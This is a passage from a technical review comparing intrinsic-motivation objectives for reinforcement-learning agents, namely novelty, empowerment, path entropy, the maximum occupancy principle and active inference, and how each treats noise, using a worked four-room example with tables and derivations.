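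Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to the choices. Three of them each added a different reward, for novelty (rarely visited states), surprise (unexpected transitions) or information gain. The fourth had no such reward, but could start with a high expected reward for untried actions. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model described most people best in all three groups, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

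A 2023 conference poster by Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, reported the same preference in 21 people. It is probably not an independent replication, because the 2-franc group also had 21 members and a key statistical result is identical. The poster does show that the researchers simulated the behavior of agents with each drive before collecting the data.

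Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that the random region was more like a television with a remote than a screen of static, because people chose when to enter, when to see another image and when to leave. The researchers compare it to endless scrolling on social media. The region also had only 50 images. Seeing all of them at least once takes about 225 random draws on average, so five rounds may have been too few to show whether people would eventually lose interest, as a count-based agent would. None of the models included a reward for control or for the variety of future paths, so the experiment can't show whether empowerment or path entropy would have described people better than novelty.

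### Indifference to noise, without a preference for control

A perfect repair would have the same limit as ideal learning progress. Once the agent had learned the four rooms, it would have no reason to prefer any of them, while the other rewards per press would still differ between rooms:

| Reward | Control room | Noise room | Harmless-noise room | Slip room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.549 |
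| Prediction error, ideal inverse-dynamics features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.549 |
| Perfect repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.451 |

Even an agent whose curiosity reward ignores noise perfectly can, while it is still learning, prefer a place where it controls nothing. Suppose the television plays its 16 pictures in a fixed loop, whatever the agent presses. If the agent knows the pictures but not their order, there are 15! possible loops, and learning the right one yields log₂ 15! = 40.25 bits of information, while learning the wiring of the lamp panel yields 4.585 bits. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore receive almost nine times as much total reward from the television, although its empowerment there is zero.

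Bhaskara and Wang's grid experiment separates the two preferences. The four moves worked equally well in both halves, so an agent that sees its position has 2 bits of one-step empowerment in any cell away from the edges, noisy or not. An agent that maximised this would have had no reason to cross from one half to the other. The Curiosity-Critic agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half because its model still had correctable errors there.

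## 2022 to 2026: the maximum occupancy principle, and the weight that decides how noise counts

Wissner-Gross and Freer's path entropy includes only states, so it combines control and noise without a way to weight them separately. In 2022, a group at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona circulated a path-entropy objective that also includes the agent's actions and gives noise its own weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in 2024 as the *maximum occupancy principle* (MOP).

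In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in order to collect rewards such as food. A MOP agent is rewarded only for the variety of its own future paths, and it looks for food or avoids danger because it can't keep acting if it dies.

### An entropy for actions and outcomes

At each step, the agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the world moves to s' with probability p(s'|s,a). The agent then earns

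−α log₂ π(a|s) − β log₂ p(s'|s,a)

so improbable actions and improbable outcomes both pay. The weight α is positive, and β is zero or more. Averaging these rewards turns them into entropies, and the agent maximises their discounted sum:

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S'|sₜ,aₜ)]

The first term measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures noise, given the action it took. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Neither term depends on how familiar the agent is with the world, so unlike a curiosity reward, this reward doesn't fade as the agent learns.

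Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of how much of its future an agent occupies. They place three conditions on C(p), the gain from a step of probability p. The gain must be larger for less probable steps, it must change smoothly with p, and the average gain from a two-step path must equal the average from the first step plus the average from the second.

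In the control room, each press has four equally likely results, so each two-press path has a probability of 1/16. C(p) = −log₂ p meets the last requirement, because the path earns 4 bits and each press earns 2. C(p) = 1 − p also falls smoothly but fails the requirement, because the path would earn 0.94 while the two presses would earn 0.75 each, or 1.5 in total.

The proof starts with a step that is certain to happen, for which the additive rule gives C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so C(1) = 0 and the step earns nothing. If a step of probability t leads to n equally likely continuations, the rule gives C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Among smooth functions that decrease as the probability p rises, only −k log p, with k positive, satisfies this for every t and n.

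In this argument, p is the probability of the action and the outcome together, π(a|s) × p(s'|s,a). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the action and outcome entropies get equal weights, α = β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then generalise to other weights. In most of their experiments they set α = 1 and β = 0, which rewards only the variety of actions. The theorem doesn't single out that setting or determine how much less noise should count than actions. The choice of β makes no difference in a world without chance, where the outcome entropy is always zero.

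Because the rewards add up step by step, the best policy satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For each action, let

Q(a) = β H(S'|s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

This is the noise that the action brings plus the discounted value of where it leads. The best policy and the value of the state are then

π(a|s) = 2^(Q(a)/α) / Σ 2^(Q(b)/α)

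V(s) = α log₂ Σ 2^(Q(b)/α)

where the sums run over all available actions b. To find V, one starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side and repeats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the process converges to the same answer from any starting guess.

The rule for π is a *softmax*, which gives better actions more probability but never gives an available action a probability of zero. In the room with the remote, suppose the future is equally good whichever button the agent presses. With α = β = 1, each ordinary button has a weight of 2⁰ = 1, and the remote, with its 4 bits of noise, has a weight of 2⁴ = 16, so the agent presses the remote 16 times out of 19, or 84% of the time. With β = 0.3 the share falls to 43%, and with β = 0 it is 25%, the same as for any other button.

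*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works out a similar case, in which one unknown bit determines how the world works. Given that bit, the action READ has only one possible outcome, while the action NOISE leads to either of two states at random. No further reward follows either action. With both weights at 1, the best policy chooses READ a third of the time and NOISE two-thirds of the time. The principle has no term for learning, so the agent gets no bonus for finding out how the world works.

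### Useless actions count in full

Every button in a given room has the same amount of noise, so a MOP agent that stays in one room presses all four equally often. With α = 1, it earns 2 bits per press for its actions plus β times the noise:

| Room | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise room | 2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Harmless-noise room | 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Slip room | 2 | 2.465 | 3.549 |

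With β = 1, the score is the total variety of the step, so untraceable choice, control and noise all count equally. The noise room scores highest by an even larger margin than under the path entropy of states, because the agent also gets 2 bits for pressing buttons that do nothing.

With β = 0, only H(A) remains, which is the sum of untraceable choice and control. The agent is then indifferent both to noise and to whether its buttons work. A room with 16 disconnected buttons would yield 4 bits per press, twice as much as the control room, although empowerment there is 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β would penalise noise and so approximate empowerment, but they do not pursue that case.

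The MOP agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on which actions the designer counts as available. In the grid worlds that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built, an agent beside a wall can't choose to walk into it, so it has fewer actions there and a reason to keep its distance. Empowerment doesn't need this convention, because walking into a wall has the same result as standing still. The MOP agent behaved differently when the researchers gave it nine actions in every living state.

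If β is 0 and every living state offers the same number of actions, the agent can get the same reward per step in all of them. Kappen's objection to causal entropic forces then also applies to MOP, and the best policy in an endless, uniform world is to act at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept this, but their agents do more interesting things because they can die. Death is an absorbing state where the agent's only action is to stay, so its reward is 0 bits per step forever.

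In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' version of the cart and pole, the agent chooses among five forces, which allows up to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of action entropy per step. It dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. An agent that earned a fixed reward for staying alive held the pole nearly upright. The MOP agent earns more from varied pushes than from careful ones, as long as they aren't fatal, so it swung the pole constantly from side to side within the limits, which the researchers describe as dancing.

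The agent also loses its reason to avoid death if the formula changes slightly. A common alternative in reinforcement learning subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from H(A), so it measures only how close the agent is to choosing at random. Random behaviour then earns 0 in every state, including death, where only one action is available. In the grid world, an agent with this reward died very quickly.

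### Noise in the simulations

β matters in four of the 2024 study's experiments. The first is a spatial version of the noisy television, set in a grid world of four connected rooms, each 5 by 5 cells with food in one corner. The agent can store 100 units of energy. Each step uses one unit, food refills the store, and the agent dies if it runs out. In the bottom-right room, the agent jumps at random to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, whatever action it chooses. Away from the walls it can end up in any of nine cells, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of noise per step.

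The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β increased, and less as the discount factor γ increased. At β = 0.3, the room attracted agents with a low γ and repelled those with a high γ. The high-γ agents, which give more weight to future reward, stayed out because they couldn't steer towards food there. Losing control did not in itself reduce their reward, since an ineffective move produces as much action entropy as an effective one.

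In the second experiment, each push on the right half of the cart's track failed with probability η, and the cart then moved as if the agent had done nothing. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0, the agent spent less time on the right as η rose. With β = 1, it spent the most time there at an intermediate η. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare this to stochastic resonance, an effect in which a moderate amount of noise works best.

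Much of that peak follows from the definition of entropy. A push that fails with probability η has two possible results, and their entropy is greatest, at 1 bit, when η is 1/2. At η = 1 every push fails, so the result is certain and nothing keeps the pole up. The reward for noise therefore rises until η = 1/2 and then falls, while the danger keeps growing. Some agents accepted much of that danger, and for some values of β and η their life expectancy fell substantially.

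The third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that dies if its body drops too low or rises too high. In one half of the arena, the simulation randomly multiplied each of 27 sensor readings, such as joint angles, by 1 + u or 1 − u after every step. The altered values became the robot's new state, so the noise was in the world itself.

| Noise size u | β = 0 | β above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No preference | No preference |
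| 0.01 | No significant preference | Prefers the noisy half |
| 0.05 or 0.07 | Avoids the noisy half | Avoids it when β is small, with attraction growing as β rises |

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that the reward for noise in this experiment is the same for every u above zero. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the possible results are. A disturbance of one part in a billion would produce the same reward as one of 7%, provided the agent's model treated the two results as different states. The size of the disturbance matters only because larger ones make the robot more likely to fall. Noise too small to have any practical effect can therefore still attract a MOP agent, and a designer could remove the attraction by rounding the sensor readings.

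### The pet behind the fence

In the fourth experiment, an agent shared a 5 by 5 arena with a pet that wandered at random. A fence down the middle column could confine the pet to one side. The agent could cross the fence freely, and could open or close it with a lever in one corner. With no weight on the noise term (β = 0), the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, it was open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the second agent as more "altruistic", because it gave up some of its own action entropy at the lever so that the pet could roam.

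With β = 0, the agent keeps using the lever even though it doesn't change where the agent can go, because using it counts as a fifth action alongside the four available in that corner (three moves and staying put). With β = 1, the pet's position matters too, because it is part of the state and the agent can't predict it. A pet next to the fence and away from the outer walls can move to any of nine cells (counting its own) when the fence is open, and to six when it is closed. Opening the fence therefore raises the noise from 2.58 to 3.17 bits per step.

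Under the formula, the agent would get the same credit for a lever that turned on a television. It would get none for the freedom of a pet that walked straight through the open fence to its bowl and lay down, because the agent could predict every step. The agent's apparent generosity depends on the pet moving at random, so the experiment shows an agent protecting the pet's unpredictability, which is only sometimes the same as the pet's freedom.

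### When a longer horizon reverses the preference

The noisy room and the robot both suggest that far-sighted or cautious agents avoid noise. The four rooms make it possible to say when. Suppose the noise room now kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, while the control room is safe. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the control room pays 2 bits per step and the noise room pays 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 bits. If the agent stays in one room until it dies, the values are

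control room: 2/(1 − γ)

noise room: 3.2/(1 − 0.9γ)

The factor 0.9 appears because the agent collects the next reward only if it survives. These formulas leave out the entropy of the death event.

| γ | Control room | Noise room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 0.857 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16.8 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 29.4 |

An agent that looks only a couple of steps ahead prefers the noise room, while one that looks ten or more steps ahead prefers the control room. Death is unpredictable, so β also rewards uncertainty about when it will come. Including this raises the noise room's reward from 3.2 to 3.22 bits and shifts the switch in preference from 0.857 to about 0.859.

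The softmax policy makes the switch gradual. Suppose the agent chooses once between two doors, one to each room, and picks each door with probability proportional to 2^(γV), where V is the value behind that door. At γ = 0.5, it picks the noise room nearly twice as often as the control room. At γ = 0.9, it picks the control room about seven times as often as the noise room, so it still enters the noise room, which is deadly, about one time in eight.

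For a general β and a probability of death d, the two rooms are equally good when

γ = 2β/(2β + d)

With β = 1 and d = 0.1, the crossing point is 0.952. An agent that puts more weight on noise therefore needs a longer horizon before it leaves. As d shrinks to zero, the crossing point approaches 1, which γ never reaches, so an agent with any positive β will stay in a perfectly safe noise room, however long its horizon. Long horizons protect a MOP agent only from televisions that are dangerous or that keep it from food.

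Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength. They note that some combinations of β and γ would keep an agent in front of a noisy television, and they link this to an earlier version of the study in which Modirshanechi and colleagues found people returning to a random region. Other combinations would make the agent avoid the television, so either behaviour fits the principle as long as β and γ are free to vary. To test the principle on people, researchers would need to estimate both numbers from one set of choices and then use them to predict another set.

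### Comparisons with empowerment and active inference

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agents with agents that maximised empowerment and agents that followed *active inference*, in both the grid world and on the cart. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a distribution over the states it prefers and acts to bring them about. In the version they used, the agent minimises its *expected free energy*, the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states it expects and the states it prefers.

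In the grid world, the empowered agent looked five steps ahead and went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells. On the cart, it kept the pole nearly upright. The active-inference agent also used only a small part of each world. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that its best policy is deterministic, except where two actions are tied. MOP agents ranged much more widely. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) had also reported this pattern for a grid world and a cart and pole.

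These comparisons show that the objectives lead to different behaviour, but variety is a poor way to rank them because a MOP agent maximises it. The empowered agent's regularity comes partly from its greedy rule, and an agent that chose among highly empowered states by softmax would behave more variably. Both worlds were deterministic in these tests, so the comparisons don't show how the objectives treat noise.

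A more basic difference is that empowerment can't be divided into rewards for single steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a counterexample in which chance takes an agent to one of two states. In one state it chooses between two actions at random, and in the other it always takes a third. The mutual information between its full sequences of actions and states is 1 bit higher than the sum over single steps. The extra bit arises because the agent's second action reveals which state it was in, but that information passed from the world to the agent, so it isn't control.

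*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats all three objectives as ways of maximising entropy under constraints. Kiefer raised several objections to the tests. The agents could see the whole state of the world, so active inference's reward for observations that reveal hidden states had no effect. The tests also used β = 0 by default, so the MOP agents were maximising only the entropy of their actions. Kiefer also disputed that active inference leads to a single fixed policy, since fuller versions of the theory also maximise the entropy of the policy.

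The objection about β does little to weaken the comparisons themselves, because they were run in deterministic worlds, where β has no effect. This also means that the evidence that MOP produces more varied behavior comes from worlds where its treatment of noise made no difference.

### Food that the agent can't see

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, repeated the comparison with hidden states. The agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. In the basic version, a full source stayed full with probability 0.8 at each step, and an empty one refilled with probability 0.2. The agent could tell whether a source was full only while standing on it. Everywhere else, its signals about the food were random. It could hold 30 units of energy, used one per step, gained 15 from a full source and died at zero.

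The agent therefore has to act on a belief, the probability it gives to each source being full. After the agent leaves a full source, its belief that the source is full falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.68 and 0.61, and approaches 0.5 if the agent stays away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote treat the agent's position, energy and beliefs together as its state, and solve the same Bellman equation as before, with β = 0 and γ = 0.99.

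The MOP agent behaved variably when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The active-inference agent's behaviour depended on a setting, d, that controls how strictly it picks the best action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the two most closely at d = 0.8, where the agents had similar policy entropy and similar lifespans:

| Measure | MOP | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
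|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

This test is fairer than the earlier ones because the agents' policies were about equally random, so it doesn't simply reward the more random policy. The MOP agent still used more of its world, but an active-inference agent with a high d lived much longer. The active-inference agent's average survival rose from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10, where it spent nearly all its time on one source. The MOP agent's lifespan was towards the low end of that range. Kiefer had wondered whether MOP agents would do as well in less predictable worlds, where avoiding risk matters more. Judged only on survival, the cautious agents did better.

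The active-inference results also depend on the size of the penalty for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculated that a penalty of about 1,382 would be consistent with the preferences they had given the agent. With that penalty the agent lived longer but explored little, and with no penalty it could even prefer starvation. They used a penalty of 100, which let the agent survive and explore. That choice probably helped active inference on the measures in the table, so it doesn't explain MOP's lead.

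The comparison with empowerment is weaker because the agent looked five steps ahead and the two sources are eight moves apart, so from one source it couldn't take the other into account. Looking ten steps ahead would have taken far more computation than the other two methods.

The 2026 experiments answer Kiefer's objection about full observation and partly answer the one about fixed policies, since they include active-inference agents that act at random to different degrees. The experiments keep β at 0. If β were positive, the noise term would measure how unpredictably the agent's own state changes, including its beliefs. The agent would earn nothing from the useless signals away from the food, because they never alter its beliefs, but it would earn β × 1 bit for checking a source it thought was full with probability 0.5.

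A belief-based MOP agent could therefore ignore some of the noise that would attract the original version, but not all of it. An agent standing on a source sees it switch at random between full and empty, which is worth β × 0.722 bits per step however long the agent has watched. A television picture would also keep its full value if the designer made it part of the visible state. Nobody has yet reported how a belief-based MOP agent behaves.

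### Whether death has low entropy

A MOP agent avoids death because the model represents it as a state where nothing varies. Kiefer's most fundamental objection is that, in a physically realistic model, dying would break down the boundary between agent and environment and produce a state of much higher entropy. An agent that maximised entropy should then find death attractive, unless its design protected that boundary.

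How widely this argument applies depends on β, the weight on noise. Suppose a dead agent has no choices left, but its remains drift at random among 2ᵏ equally likely states. Death then yields a reward of β × k bits per step, forever, compared with 2 bits in the control room. With β = 1, any k above 2 makes death the better option. With β = 0.3, k has to exceed 6.67, so 128 equally likely states are enough, and a decaying body has far more. With β = 0, death yields no reward, however disordered the remains are.

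Setting β to 0 therefore avoids the problem, but in a way that supports Kiefer's main point. The agent stays alive only because its designer has decided which changes count as its actions and has given a dead agent just one action. Kiefer regards this division into actions and states as an unstated constraint, similar to the control that empowerment explicitly requires. The two most natural settings therefore both have a drawback. Equal weights can make a realistic death attractive, and β = 0 prevents this but gives up the equal weights that follow from the additivity argument.

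Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept this reading. They cite Kiefer's view that the constraint is explicit in active inference and implicit in MOP, and they agree that the agent's apparent will to survive comes from how the model treats terminal states. In their simulations, they fixed the value of every zero-energy state at 0, so the simulations can't test whether the principle would still favour survival if death were as disordered as Kiefer describes.

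## 2008 to 2026: do the measures share one drive to keep options open?

The slogan "keep your options open" began as a claim about goals. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a "universal" utility that could stand in for goods as different as sugar for a bacterium and money for a person. By "universal" they meant that the same formula applies to every agent and environment. They also wanted it to be local, so that an agent could judge its position from the next few steps without waiting to see whether it survives.

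As evidence, they applied the formula to several unrelated problems. One was the pole on a cart. In another, they evolved sensors for a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Each sensor reported which of its sampling points picked up the strongest signal, and sensors that gave the agent more four-step empowerment had more offspring. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters of points, which indicated roughly where the agent was. Further out, the best sensors were arcs, which indicated only the direction of the source.

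In another test, a Sony robot dog tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, which was a book for part of the time. Klyubin and colleagues searched for two-state memories that would raise the robot's empowerment, and the best ones generally tracked whether the book was there. The book mattered because it changed how the head movements affected the sensor.

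These results show that one formula gives sensible answers in many settings. Klyubin and colleagues thought it unlikely that organisms measure and maximise empowerment directly, but suggested that evolution might favour something close to it. They didn't claim that curiosity or path entropy measured the same thing as empowerment, and claims uniting several objectives came later.

### Generalised empowerment and the kicked force

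Stas Tiomkin, Ilya Nemenman, Daniel Polani and Naftali Tishby put empowerment and a version of the causal entropic force into one formula. Their paper, *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, first circulated in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2024. It defines *generalised empowerment* as

max over p(a) of I(actions in the first Tₐ steps; states from step Tₐ + ΔT to step Tₑ)

The agent acts for Tₐ steps, waits for ΔT steps, and then the states count until step Tₑ. Different settings give different measures:

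- If the agent acts until the end and only the final state counts, the formula gives ordinary empowerment.
- If the agent acts once and the whole path afterwards counts, it gives the "kicked" causal entropic force.
- If the agent acts once and only a very distant state counts, it gives a controlled version of the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly the effect of a small push grows.

The kick changes what the causal entropic force measures. Mutual information includes only the variation in future paths that the first action explains and leaves out the rest. According to Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, the agent then maximises *susceptibility*, which is how strongly the path responds to its action, rather than the entropy of the path.

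Over ten presses, the kicked version gives 2 bits in the control room, because the first lamp reveals the first press, and 0 bits in the noise room, where nothing reveals it. The original path entropy ranks the noise room higher.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues tested all three settings on a hanging pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Looking half a second ahead, each agent rocked the pendulum until it reached the top, after about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and 10 with the other two. Each then kept it upright with very small corrections. This is good evidence that different ways of measuring control can lead to the same behaviour. But the random pushes were equally strong everywhere, and the test didn't include the original, unkicked force, so it can't show that an objective that rewards noise belongs to the same family.

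### Entropy under a constraint

In 2025, Kiefer made the broadest claim, arguing that empowerment, active inference and the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) all maximise entropy under constraints. An empowered agent needs varied actions, but their effects must be recognisable. An active-inference agent must keep finding evidence for its model of the world, which includes the states it prefers. A MOP agent has no explicit constraint, but Kiefer finds one in how the designer divides the world into actions and states.

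The link between empowerment and active inference depends on splitting expected free energy into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes an agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state, so an agent reduces ambiguity by going where its senses are reliable. Kiefer cites an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference "when we can ignore risk".

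Ambiguity differs from noise in the sense used here. The agent in the four rooms sees the whole state, so ambiguity is zero everywhere, even in front of the television, where the pictures are random but perfectly visible. Only risk can therefore make the agent prefer one room to another.

Suppose the agent has no preference among the 32 states in the four rooms. The expected free energy of pressing a button is then

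log₂ 32 − H(S'|A) = 5 − noise

This gives 5 bits in the control room, 1 in the noise room, 4 in the harmless-noise room and 3.451 in the slip room. The agent minimises expected free energy, so it chooses the television. Even an agent without preferences can't ignore risk, because equal preferences favour actions that scatter the outcomes widely. If the agent strongly preferred one particular lamp, it would choose the control room, so whether active inference seeks or avoids noise depends on the agent's preferences.

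Kiefer's own derivation has a problem that also concerns noise. Both Kiefer's preprint and the published version write the mutual information between a policy π and the final observation o as H(π) − H(o|π). The two correct forms, which Kiefer gives earlier in the paper, are

I(π;o) = H(π) − H(π|o) = H(o) − H(o|π)

The derivation takes its first term from one form and its second from the other, so the result equals mutual information only when policies and observations have the same entropy.

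The mixed formula penalises every unpredictable observation, so Kiefer concludes that empowerment makes agents seek predictable ones. But the ceiling light in the harmless-noise room is unpredictable and doesn't reduce empowerment, because the lamp still reveals which button the agent pressed. Kiefer is right that empowerment maximises entropy under a constraint, though the constraint is that outcomes must reveal the agent's actions, whether or not those outcomes are predictable.

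### How much each objective counts noise

A sum of entropies can combine different things, so the weights below show how much each objective counts untraceable choice, control and noise in a single step. They are this report's own calculation and assume equally likely presses, which also maximise the agent's control in the four rooms.

| Objective | Untraceable choice | Control | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
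| Empowerment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State-path entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum occupancy principle (α = 1) | 1 | 1 | β |
| Prediction error, fully learned | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When each action always leads to its own distinct outcome, untraceable choice and noise are both zero. Empowerment, state-path entropy and MOP then all equal the entropy of the agent's actions, while prediction error is zero once the agent has finished learning. In such a world, it is reasonable to say that the first three measure how many options an agent has.

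The outcomes have to be distinct as well as certain. If four buttons worked two lamps, with two buttons for each lamp, empowerment and state-path entropy would be 1 bit. MOP would still be 2 bits, because it includes the choice between buttons that do the same thing.

Noise then reverses the rankings. Empowerment ranks the control room above the noise room, while state-path entropy, prediction error and MOP with any positive β rank the noise room first. MOP with β = 0 scores them equally. The noise room has 6 bits of variety, none of them under the agent's control, so the one part the first three objectives share contributes nothing there.

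Equal scores don't guarantee the same behaviour either, even without noise, as the empowered and MOP agents on the cart showed. An agent can keep all its options open by staying where they are available, but a MOP agent earns its reward by taking them at random.

### Whether a negative β gives empowerment

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues noted that a negative β would approximate empowerment. With β = −1, the score for a step is H(A) − H(S'|A), which is the same mixture that appears in Kiefer's derivation. It exceeds the control in the step by

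H(A|S') − H(S'|A) = H(A) − H(S')

The match is therefore exact only when the actions and outcomes have the same entropy. In the control room and the slip room, the actions and outcomes each have 2 bits.

| Room | Empowerment | MOP, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 | 2 |
| Noise room | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless-noise room | 2 | 1 |
| Slip room | 0.451 | 0.451 |

In the harmless-noise room, the agent loses 1 bit because of a ceiling light that doesn't interfere with its choices. In the noise room, it gains 2 bits for pressing useless buttons and loses 4 for the pictures, so it scores below zero, although channel capacity can never be negative.

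No single β works in all four rooms, because the harmless-noise room requires β = 0, the noise room β = −0.5 and the slip room β = −1. The loss of empowerment depends on whether the noise makes actions harder to distinguish, but a single weight applies equally to all noise.

MOP comes close to empowerment only when β is negative. Any negative β ranks the rooms in nearly the same order as empowerment: control room, harmless-noise room, slip room, noise room. Empowerment differs only in tying the first two. But Kiefer calls a negative β "a departure from the spirit of MOP", and it conflicts with MOP's original reason for measuring entropy, a theorem that gives actions and outcomes equal positive weights.

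### Judging the rooms by the goals they serve

None of these scores shows which objective measures options correctly, since each defines options in its own way. An outside standard is how useful a position would be to an agent that had goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The value V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect for that goal. Power is then

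POWER(s,γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward, however far ahead the agent looks.

In an example by Turner and colleagues, each state's reward is drawn independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can permanently settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

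For an agent that cares only about the next step, power reduces to the average reward it can expect from its best button:

average over goals of [max over a of Σ p(s'|a) R(s')]

The same random rewards give each of the four rooms a value:

- In the control room, the agent picks the best of four states, so it expects 4/5 = 0.8.
- In the noise room, every button gives the average of the same 16 rewards, so it expects 0.5 whichever it presses.
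- In the harmless-noise room, each button gives the average of two rewards. These averages lie closer to the middle than single rewards do, so the best of four is only 0.712.
- In the slip room, the agent gets its chosen state half the time and a random one otherwise, so it expects ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65.

The noise room has the most states, but it is worth no more than a room with a single state. For about 93% of these goals, the control room offers a higher expected reward. Nothing in the noise room is dangerous and its average state is as good as any other room's, so the difference comes entirely from the agent's inability to choose its state there.

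MOP with a negative β ranks the rooms as this standard does. Empowerment's ranking is compatible with it but ties the control room with the harmless-noise room. Fully learned prediction error and MOP with a positive β both reverse the standard's order. State-path entropy also puts the noise room first, and it ties the control room with the slip room. MOP with β = 0 doesn't distinguish between the rooms.

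### How much depends on the goals

With independent rewards, the agent might care about any detail of a state, including the ceiling light. If goals concerned only the lamps, the harmless-noise room would be worth 0.8, the same as the control room, and empowerment's equal scores for the two rooms would be correct.

Another natural set of goals gives the same tie. Suppose the agent wants to reach one of the 32 states, chosen at random, and nothing else has any value. The target is in the control room with probability 4/32, and the agent can then reach it for certain. It is in the harmless-noise room with probability 8/32, but the agent then reaches it only half the time. The overall chance of reaching the target is therefore 0.125 for both rooms. It is 0.078 for the slip room and 0.031 for the noise room, so the rooms rank in the same order as they do by empowerment.

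Empowerment and the goal average can also disagree, because noise that leaves empowerment unchanged can still lower the reward an agent can expect. If the ceiling light had 16 random settings instead of two, the harmless-noise room would still have 2 bits of empowerment. With independent rewards, however, each button's expected reward would be the average of 16 rewards, and the best button would be worth only about 0.57. That is less than the slip room's 0.65, even though the slip room has less than a quarter of the empowerment.

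Turner and colleagues point out that their measure depends on the distribution of goals. If an agent's only goal is to be in a state it can't leave, for example, it has the greatest possible power there. No set of goals is neutral, but the control room is worth more than the noise room in every version calculated here.

The standard also depends on how easily the agent can reverse its moves. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. If the agent could step freely between the noise room and the control room, the difference at γ = 0.99 would be at most 0.01 times that range. A far-sighted agent therefore loses little by visiting a television it can leave at any time, though it gains nothing by staying.

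In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a related result by asking which choices are most likely to be rational for an agent with random desires. Gallow assumes that the strength of the agent's desire for each outcome follows the same normal distribution, and that different actions never lead to the same outcome. An action is then more likely to be the best choice if it leaves less to chance. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes, which is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.25 for 16 equally likely ones.

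This is because averaging over possible outcomes makes an unpredictable action's value less extreme, so the action is less likely to be very bad but also less likely to be the best. In the room with the remote, the remote is the best button for about 14% of randomly chosen desires, compared with 29% for each ordinary button. But a MOP agent with β = 1 presses the remote 84% of the time, and an agent rewarded for fully learned prediction error always presses it.

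Gallow also proves that if there are only two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. Uncertainty becomes a disadvantage only when the uncertain action has to beat several others.

### Variety as a problem and as a resource

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, separated two kinds of variety in the 1950s with his *law of requisite variety*. The law is about an agent that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it about. If different disturbances always produce different outcomes when the agent gives the same response, then

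H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

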